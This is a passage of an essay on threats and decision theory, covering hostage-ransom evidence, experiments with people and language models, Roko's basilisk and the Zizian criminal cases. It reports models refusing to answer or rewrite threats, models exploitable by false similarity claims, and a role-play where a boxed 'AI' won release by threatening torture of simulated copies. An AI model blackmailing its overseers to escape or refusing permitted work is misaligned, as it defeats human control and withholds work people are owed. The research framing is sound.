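Even when nobody pays, a kidnapping can bring a group publicity, embarrass governments and protect the group from bombing. *Four Myths About Ransoms* says that terrorists' first demands are usually political and that ransom is often a "Plan B". The Islamic State reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley, and the essay takes this as a sign that the group was not very interested in being paid. Holding a hostage whose government refuses to pay can also help captors get money from other governments. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argues that captors use Americans to drive up ransoms and encourage other countries to pay. If killing one hostage makes the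 other hostages' governments pay faster, captors profit from carrying out the threat, so a government's refusal to pay no longer removes their reason to make it.

Governments' public positions are an unreliable guide to what they do. The Tupamaros seized the British ambassador to Uruguay in January 1971 and released him eight months later, although Uruguay had freed no prisoners in exchange. A British newspaper reported in 2002 that the release had followed a secret payment of £42,000. In 1971 the release had seemed to show that firmness worked, and Britain has officially refused concessions ever since.

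A story about Soviet toughness may be just as misleading. In 1985, kidnappers in Beirut seized four Soviet diplomats and killed one of them. According to the popular version, Soviet agents cut off the ear of a relative of the group's leader, and the kidnappers then released the other three. Soviet officials later told Jenkins that they had persuaded Syria to stop fighting the militia the kidnappers were acting for. If so, a researcher who relied on the popular version would record the case as a refusal when it was a concession.

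The American policy has never covered everyone who might pay for an American. The US government discourages families and companies from paying ransoms but does not stop them, and it has let other governments make concessions to free Americans. When it sold arms to Iran in the 1980s, captors in Lebanon released some hostages and seized others, so that they always had more to trade. Kidnappers may also suspect a deal where there was none. In 118 of the 356 American cases, nobody identified the kidnappers, and Jenkins thinks most of these kidnappers were criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs would not care whether the government or the victim's employer paid.

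Kidnappings can also stop for reasons unrelated to anyone's willingness to pay. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, which suggests that conceding encouraged the guerrillas. Uruguay refused such demands, but by the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries, after brutal campaigns destroyed the groups responsible. In the United States, families have routinely paid ransoms, but kidnapping for ransom is rare because the police catch almost everyone who tries it, as Selten's model would predict.

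Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. This does not necessarily contradict Jenkins, since a group can lose some members and still be able to kidnap people.

### What refusing costs the hostages

The evidence about people already in captivity is more consistent. In March 2013, kidnappers in Syria seized a British and an Italian aid worker who were travelling together. The same group held them in the same prison. It released the Italian in May 2014 and beheaded the Briton four months later.

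The next table combines New America's counts of hostages with the release rates that Loertscher and Milton found.

| Nationality | Government's reported practice | Hostages taken, 2001–2016 | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Refuses | 225 | 16% |
| British | Refuses | 137 | 24% |
| French | Has sometimes paid or exchanged prisoners | 143 | 69% |
| Italian | Has sometimes paid or exchanged prisoners | 148 | 81% |

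Jihadist groups executed 47% of the Americans they held, compared with 12% of other Westerners. According to New America, jihadist captors freed 81% of EU hostages (excluding Britons), 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but all four American hostages died.

Refusing to pay is probably only part of the reason. Jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain and had other motives for killing their citizens. But jihadists released French hostages much more often, even though France also had a bad reputation among them. Rescue attempts are another difference. According to PBS, Christopher Mellon, who led the writing of New America's report, said that countries such as Germany and Italy lack the military capacity to launch them. Attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists resulted in the hostage's death 20%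 of the time.

Some captors may kill a hostage before anyone has had a chance to refuse to pay. Loertscher and Milton found that 73% of jihadists' executions of Western hostages took place within the first 30 days of captivity. The Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 of its hostages in Syria until many months after it had captured some of them.

In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, French President Sarkozy resolved to pay ransoms less often and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's database, 12 came after that raid. But France had changed its approach to both ransoms and rescues, and several of the deaths resulted from raids or were reprisals for them. France also still paid in some cases, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

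The psychologist Marc Mertes (2022), in *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma*, compared hostage-takings by what the authorities conceded rather than by the hostages' nationality. In data from recent decades, when authorities met even part of the captors' demands, fewer hostages were casualties and a safe release was more likely. Authorities may be more willing to concede to captors who seem likely to keep a bargain, which could explain some of the difference. Still, these results agree with the national comparisons. Mertes accepts that concessions also make future abductions more likely.

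To compare the two effects roughly, suppose that jihadists take 100 Americans under the present policy and free 25 of them, so that 75 do not come home. If conceding led to 87% more kidnappings, they would take 187. If the captors freed more than 60% of them, fewer than 75 would fail to come home. At the EU rate of 81%, about 36 would not come home.

Nobody knows whether captors would treat Americans that much better if Washington paid. The calculation also combines estimates from different databases, gives no weight to what the extra 87 hostages suffer if they survive, and leaves out people whom terrorists might kill using the ransom money. But it shows that the 87% estimate alone does not establish that refusing to pay saves hostages' lives.

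### Captors who forecast too late

A kidnapper who seizes whoever is nearby reverses the order of events in mechanical blackmail, because he can estimate whether anyone will pay only after he has captured the hostage and learned who they are. A reputation for refusing to pay cannot protect a person he has already taken. It may even put that person in more danger, if he ransoms the hostages whose governments will pay and kills the others for publicity.

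Argentina in the early 1970s is a better example of kidnappers who chose victims by expected payment. The government refused concessions, so the guerrillas turned to companies. They first demanded food for the poor, then cash, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the kidnappers took local employees instead. Refusing concessions may have protected government officials, but partly by diverting the kidnappers to people whose employers would pay. So the assumption behind the hostage analogy is plausible for captors who want money and can select their victims beforehand.

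Even in such cases, the captors were responding to past payments and public statements. If the newspaper was right about the British ambassador, Britain gained a reputation for firmness from a case in which it had paid, and later kidnappers could respond only to that reputation. An acausal incentive would require captors who could tell apart two governments with identical records and announcements by working out how each would decide. Researchers cannot identify such captors from databases of past kidnappings, which record only what governments said and did.

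## Experiments with people and with language models

Controlled experiments can separate influences that are mixed together in kidnapping records. One is public opinion, since an elected government that has promised never to make concessions may make them if voters want the hostage back.

### Public support for refusing

*Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) reports three online studies with 1,547 Americans. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "the government should never concede to terrorist demands."

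In the first study, 301 people read only that terrorists abduct people and threaten to kill them unless the authorities concede. Average support for the policy was 4.96. When asked for their reasons, 32% mentioned deterring future attacks or demands and 8.5% mentioned saving the hostages. Another 43% wanted the government to decide case by case.

The second study varied what 417 new participants knew. Average support was:

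- 5.50 among people who received no information about the effects of concessions
- 4.46 among those who read that concessions make a safe release more likely
- 5.46 among those who read that concessions encourage more abductions
- 4.80 among those who read both statements

The warning about future abductions made no difference, probably because people already believed it. Those who received no information rated the likelihood of further attacks at 6.05 out of 7. The news that concessions help hostages did change opinions, although people found it less credible. Both statements cited "recent studies" as if the matter were settled, but the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is mixed.

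In the third study, 829 people imagined reading a newspaper article about a kidnapped journalist. The captors want $1 million, have a reputation for keeping agreements, and will kill him if the government refuses. Mertes and colleagues varied three details:

- **Use of the ransom.** Support for the policy averaged 3.79 when the captors would probably spend the money on their communities, and 4.32 when they would probably spend it on more attacks.
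- **Majority opinion.** Some articles cited a poll in which most people wanted to save lives whenever possible, and others a poll in which most people opposed granting terrorists' demands. This had no clear effect on support for the policy, but people who read the first version thought paying was more appropriate (4.79 against 4.33).
- **A petition.** It urged the government either to pay or not to pay. The odds that a participant came down on the side of paying were about four times as high when that meant leaving the petition unsigned, which suggests that many people simply preferred not to sign.

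Overall support in the third study was 4.06, about a point lower than in the other two. Even people who read that the ransom would fund attacks supported the policy less than participants in the first study had. This is consistent with the time-inconsistency that Sandler and Arce describe, in which a pledge is easier to support before anyone has been kidnapped. But the third study also gave people much more information, which Mertes and colleagues think explains the lower figure. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only whether there was a particular hostage.

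The participants leaned liberal, and older and more conservative people supported the policy more in all three studies. Mertes and colleagues also measured support with a single question about imaginary or general cases. Voters might react differently to a real hostage whose family appears on television.

### Newcomb's problem with real money

Other experiments have tested how people respond to a prediction of what they will choose. The experimenters had no working predictor, so they told participants that one existed.

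In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) recounts a version of Newcomb's problem that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. Forty people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box contained 20 points, and the other contained either 250 or nothing. The experimenters also said that 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

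On these figures, taking one box is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points under EDT, and taking both is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of people took one box. But the program did not exist, and Neal estimates that only about a dollar was at stake, so participants had little reason to think hard or to question what they heard.

Shafir and Tversky suspected that uncertainty itself leads some people to take one box. In their prisoner's dilemmas, people sometimes cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, although they would have betrayed him if they had known, whether he had cooperated or betrayed them. Similarly, someone who would take both boxes if she could see inside them might take only one when she can't, even if she has no view about what her choice reveals.

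A control group can test this explanation. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes, one with $1 and the other with $3 or nothing. Some participants heard that an AI had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly. Others heard that a random device had decided, so they were equally uncertain but had no prediction to consider. Another study used imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire an applicant, based on a prediction of whether she will attend interviews elsewhere. She must now decide whether to accept another interview, and declining it corresponds to taking one box.

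| Study | No prediction, or a random device | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes, 200 people | 26.0% took one box | 41.0% | not tested |
| 2: boxes, 601 people | 15.3% | 45.0%, or 42.0% after a chat with the AI | not tested |
| 3: imaginary situations, 303 people | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Uncertainty alone can't explain these differences. Even when a random device had filled the box, 15% to 26% of people took one box, giving up a dollar for no apparent reason. Some of the one-boxers in the AI groups presumably did the same, so the effect of the supposed prediction is the difference between the groups, which was 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second.

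Naito and Shirado think the AI led people towards evidential reasoning, but their figures don't fit EDT neatly. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the forecasts are more than two-thirds accurate. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes one box worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14 under EDT. One-boxers' estimates also did not differ significantly from two-boxers'. Some people may have estimated more than two-thirds, but many one-boxers probably were not maximizing expected money by either theory.

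The AI made no real predictions. In the first study, it assumed everyone would take one box, so the one-boxers each missed out on a dollar. In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, one-boxers won nothing, but 30.6% of people still took one box in the last round.

These results show that a supposed forecast can influence people even when it has no basis. They do not show whether the influence was rational, because a causal theorist can accept every figure and still think the one-boxers made a common mistake. The participants faced no threat, and taking one box cost them at most a dollar. They also could not commit themselves before the supposed prediction, so the experiments do not test whether people would use a commitment to deter a threatener, as Schelling advised targets to do.

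### Building a predictor that works

Neal argues that an experimenter could run a genuine Newcomb problem with present-day methods by sorting people into groups. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. Its forecasts are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box at Naito and Shirado's stakes.

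Learning those percentages would take some deception. People's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they would really do, so the experimenter would first have to convince a large sample that the predictor already worked. Participants must also not know both which group they are in and how the predictor treats that group. With that knowledge, a participant's choice would give her no further evidence about the box, and a follower of EDT would also take both boxes.

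Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such an experiment. A follower of FDT would agree, because the forecast does not depend on the participant's decision procedure, just as the forecast based on nationality does not in MacAskill's example. So even a genuine experiment of this kind would not test the acausal incentive that policy-based theories recognize. Testing that incentive would require a predictor that models how a particular participant decides, which is easier to arrange when the participant is a computer program.

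### Redirecting threats

Researchers can also put the same threat to a program many times and change one detail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) did this with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tested whether a model could adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats, as Alice did with her platinum sphere. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money.

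The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for an entry in its business directory. The company threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant (the ordinary threat) or to burn the same amount of its own money (the redirected threat). Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers wanted the model to give in to redirected threats exactly as often as to ordinary ones, without becoming more willing to give in to pointless ones.

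Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

1. A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. *Fine-tuning*, which means further training on examples, taught the model to answer redirected threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
3. A three-step method used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a redirected threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
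4. A variant of the three-step method used a model with special training for the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often the model gave in. The differences between scenarios matter more than the overall rates, which depend heavily on the instructions. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, so the researchers changed the prompt until the answers varied. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones until the prompt warned them not to.

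Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, and the three-step method did almost as well. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. Unlike the other methods, it also detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats. To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, and estimated how much each method changed the models' choices.

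| Method | Match between redirected and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | A bit over 5% when the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% when it did not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, mainly because it more often refused to answer. GPT-4's scores showed no such drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

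The three-step method works without making the model care about burning money, because the model that decides whether to give in is never told about the threat to burn it. The method that failed was the simple prompt, which did ask the model to care. An agent's instructions, or its own description of its goals, may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond to a threat.

These experiments test only part of Baumann's proposal. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener chose what to threaten. If an agent treats both kinds of threat alike, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but they did not test this. The models are also old. The fine-tuning took place in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced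 answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Which theory language models favour

In 2024 Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others released a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. They found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

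This doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, because capable models may also have read different texts or gone through different training. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a preference for EDT over CDT might be a preference for FDT, which agrees with EDT on many of the questions. Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and, after setting aside some flawed ones, was left with 17. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so a preference for FDT would not explain the disagreement. Ordinary EDT differs from both its updateless form and FDT on only two of the 17.

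Another 16 of the answers that departed from EDT came from questions that Cooper considers confounded, meaning a model could give the "CDT" answer without agreeing with CDT. The discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's documentation, includes an example. An AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counted towards CDT, but someone who favours EDT could also think no warning was necessary.

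### How models treat a similar partner

A model's answers to questions about decision theory may not match what it does in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. One model's choice could not affect the other's, and with only one round, neither could build a reputation. The similarity score could therefore give a model a reason to cooperate only through the connection between the two players' decisions.

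Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise betray them. Suppose the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal, and 0 for cooperating with a player who betrays. If the score is 60%, the expected payoff on this reading is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for cooperating and 1 for betraying, so the model should cooperate.

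When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. With a score, the models differed widely:

- Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every score. Its written reasoning often treated the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect, as a follower of CDT would.
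- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.
- GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus are different models, so Haiku's behaviour doesn't contradict Opus's answers. But it shows why researchers should give the same model both the questions and the game before concluding that it follows a particular theory. The percentages are also rough, because there were only ten answers at each score.

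Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In later tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, much as people responded to an AI that had predicted nothing. A player that intended to betray such a model could benefit from convincing it that the two of them were alike.

Results from repeated games need a different interpretation, because cooperation and punishment can affect what the other player does next. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) played several rounds with partners that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. This resembles refusing to give in to extortion, but a model that chose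 only by the effects of its actions could also have held back cooperation because doing so might change its partner's behaviour. That reason disappears in the last round, where the three models no longer behaved alike.

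## People who took predicted threats seriously

Naito and Shirado's participants risked a dollar at most, but a few people outside the laboratory have believed that something far worse depended on what others could predict about them. Their stories, like medical case reports, can show that this happens but not how often.

### The deleted post

Roko's July 2010 post about a punishing AI mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, who had worried about the idea so much that it caused terrible nightmares. The person wanted to stay anonymous. The best-known evidence that the argument harmed anyone is therefore a second-hand remark about an unnamed person whose fear began before the post appeared. Years later, a commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* had the impression that this person was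 prone to anxiety and obsession. If so, the argument may have given an existing anxiety a new focus.

The same discussion contains an even weaker report, about a role-playing experiment in which one player is a confined AI and the other is its guard. One participant believed that a guard had at least once released the "AI" after a threat like the one Armstrong described, to torture simulated copies of the guard. Even if this is accurate, the guard was responding to a threat made within a game.

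Yudkowsky replied furiously to Roko, calling him an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligent AIs deciding whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the AIs a motive to carry out the blackmail. He wanted to keep anyone from supplying that motive, and also to spare people nightmares, so he deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. The ban lasted about five years.

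Deleting Roko's post made the idea famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on Less Wrong, and inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the blog's users believed the argument. The users could not easily correct this on their own site, and RationalWiki was the main source on the affair for several years. Some outlets then got the argument backwards, reporting that Roko wanted to frighten people into helping the AI. But when someone in the original discussion pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring the Institute an angry mob than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

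Readers often cite the episode as proof that suppressing an idea on the internet spreads it. A commenter objected that nobody hears about successful censorship, so people can count only the failures.

### Yudkowsky's later account

In 2014 Yudkowsky described his reaction as foolish. He had been shocked that someone who thought an idea would get its readers tortured would immediately publish it. He said he had made things worse by not explaining that he did not think Roko was right. Roko's version seemed obviously wrong to him, but he feared that somebody might repair it, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about either version.

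One critic thought deleting the post was irresponsible even if the danger was real. If a proposed design for an AI might lead it to torture people, its designers needed to know, and Less Wrong was where people discussed such designs. Rob Bensinger, who wrote *A few misconceptions*, agreed that the ban on discussing the argument was a mistake, but not for this reason. He said that if discussing it did put people at risk, the discussion should start in private, and if it didn't, the argument was a bad one and little was lost by not discussing it. The critic answered that there was no private list of everyone who might one day build such an AI.

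A third possibility, which Bensinger leaves out, is closer to what happened. An argument can be wrong and still frighten people who can't see why. While the ban lasted, a worried reader could easily learn that Less Wrong's founder had treated the subject as dangerous, but would have had more trouble finding the objections that might have reassured her.

### How many people believed it

In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time," which described Less Wrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk and claimed that at least some of them accepted all of its premises. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Auerbach did not address how many, if any, really did. Commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main points, and Bensinger thought the belief that users were frightened came mainly from the ban. Gwern, a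 prominent user, said that only a few people seemed to take the argument very seriously, and that outsiders who spoke confidently about its victims did not know any.

Another user thought this defence was incomplete because, although almost nobody accepted Roko's exact argument, many readers thought something similar might work. By his own account, Yudkowsky deleted the post partly because he feared an unknown variant, which supports the claim in his case. Neither Slate nor its critics gave a count of how many other readers thought this.

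The comments under the original post can't be used to estimate how many readers took the threat seriously. People who thought the argument was silly could say so freely, while those who feared that attention to it was dangerous had a reason to keep quiet. The ban then made it harder for either group to speak. Readers could also worry about the argument without believing it, since someone who gave it a 1% chance of being right might still lose sleep. The 2023 Q&A for anxious readers and a questioner still seeking reassurance in 2026 show that the fear outlasted the first incident. They are poor evidence of how common it is, since people who feel no anxiety don't ask for help with it.

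### LaSota's writings

The second case is much graver, but its connection with decision theory is much less certain. Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, whom the authorities have called its apparent leader. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, from January 2026, describes the members as young computer scientists who share radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence. News organisations link the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of two members.

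The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's AI would punish people for not trying, so two incompatible threats were apparently each vivid enough to frighten someone.

She also took a position on refusing, in a thought experiment that others have reposted in discussions of FDT. An emperor enjoys watching his bear hunt captives. A captive can't outrun the bear, but has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around trees. The emperor would rather not release the bear on someone who won't run, because that spoils its training. So one captive shouts that she will stand still and bare her throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, studies her, tells her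 she is bluffing, and opens the cage.

LaSota reportedly answered that the captive should stand still. The captive would then be keeping to a policy that has just failed to protect her, like the blackmail target who has already received the letter. People who discuss the two cases disagree about them in much the same way.

If the emperor is equally accurate about everyone and releases the bear whenever he expects a chase, the policies compare as follows:

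- A captive who would run faces the bear 99% of the time and then has a 75% chance of dying, so she dies about 74% of the time.
- A captive who would stand still faces the bear only when he misreads her, so she dies 1% of the time.

Standing still remains the better policy as long as he is right more than about 57% of the time. If he opens the cage for everybody, a 75% chance of death becomes a certainty.

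### The criminal cases

The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. Later reports describe new charges and hearings, but no verdict over any of the deaths.

As of January 2026, two members of the Zizians were awaiting trial in California over a 2022 attack on a landlord in which another member died. Prosecutors have charged a third member with killing the same landlord in January 2025. The parents of Michelle Zajko, also a member, died in a shooting in Pennsylvania in 2022. In June 2026, prosecutors charged her with killing them, as Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*.

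In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, during a traffic stop in January 2025, and could face the death penalty. In late September 2026 the court held its first hearing in the case for more than a year. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) reports that the government was still sharing its evidence with the defence. The judge set the next hearing for 23 November.

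Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and another member in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in trucks on his property. All three face state trespassing, gun and drug charges. The court postponed their trial from February to June 2026, and the case is reportedly on hold. LaSota also faces a federal gun charge and will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged her over any of the six deaths, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian newspaper report that draws on coverage of the November hearing.

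NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how the Vermont shooting began. Law enforcement officers say they stopped the car for an immigration check because a database wrongly listed the visa of Youngblut's companion, Felix Bauckholt, as expired. They allege that Youngblut got out and fired without warning, and that agents shot Bauckholt dead when Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. The defence says the agents already knew the visa was valid. It says that more than half an hour into the stop, they decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling," and the shooting followed. No court has yet ruled on which account is correct.

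### What is known about motive

No good source ties LaSota's views about threats to any of these acts. The beliefs that The Independent attributes to the group don't include a decision theory, and sharing LaSota's politics or diet doesn't show that a defendant shared her view of blackmail. Zajko, one of the defendants, doesn't mention predictors in her own explanation of the prosecutions either. She claims in court filings that the authorities arrested the group to stop its members from clearing Youngblut, and she blames the Vermont shooting on a culture of impunity among federal agents.

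Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality and knows the surrounding community, has also speculated about the group's state of mind. She told The New York Times that believing AI will bring either utopia or everyone's death already creates some of the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Her conjecture concerns how much people thought was at stake, which could make someone reckless under any decision theory.

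A blog that recommends never giving in may have had no influence on a shooting in which somebody did not give in, since people with no interest in decision theory also resist arrest and attack landlords. Evidence of a link would have to come from something like a defendant's messages or testimony from the time, and none has appeared in the reporting on these cases.

### Opponents who cannot predict

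The writings can illustrate a mistake even if nobody acted on them. The emperor releases the bear because of what he reads in the captive's face, but police officers giving an order are more like the threatener who follows through regardless of what he foresees. If the police expect someone to resist, they are likely to send more officers, so a disposition to resist makes the encounter more dangerous without preventing it.

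The Vermont case shows how little such opponents may know. A hotel employee had called the police because the pair wore black tactical clothing and Youngblut seemed to be carrying a gun. Whatever the clothing was for, it attracted surveillance instead of keeping people away. According to the defence filing described by NEPM, agents watching the pair in a car park mistook a roll of aluminium foil for a bolt cutter or a snow scraper. Observers who knew so little could not have modelled either person's decision-making well enough to predict how they would respond to a threat.

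A reader who lies awake over Roko's AI is frightened without cause, because she overrates her own forecast of a machine that doesn't exist. Someone who refuses every demand from a landlord or a police officer, believing that the other person can foresee the refusal and will back off, may turn a dispute over money or an ordinary arrest into a fight.

Neither mistake refutes FDT. Under that theory, people should give in when the other side's forecasts are too poor, so a rule of never giving in is stricter than FDT. But people can rarely measure how accurate those forecasts are, and someone who is frightened or angry may overestimate their accuracy. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them, and a correct standard could still be a dangerous procedure for such a person.

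Nobody knows how often this happens. Many people have read about the basilisk or about refusing blackmail, and newspapers did not report on those who carried on as before. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to identify, before anything had gone wrong, people who accept policy-based theories, and compare how they handle real disputes with how similar people who don't accept those theories handle them.
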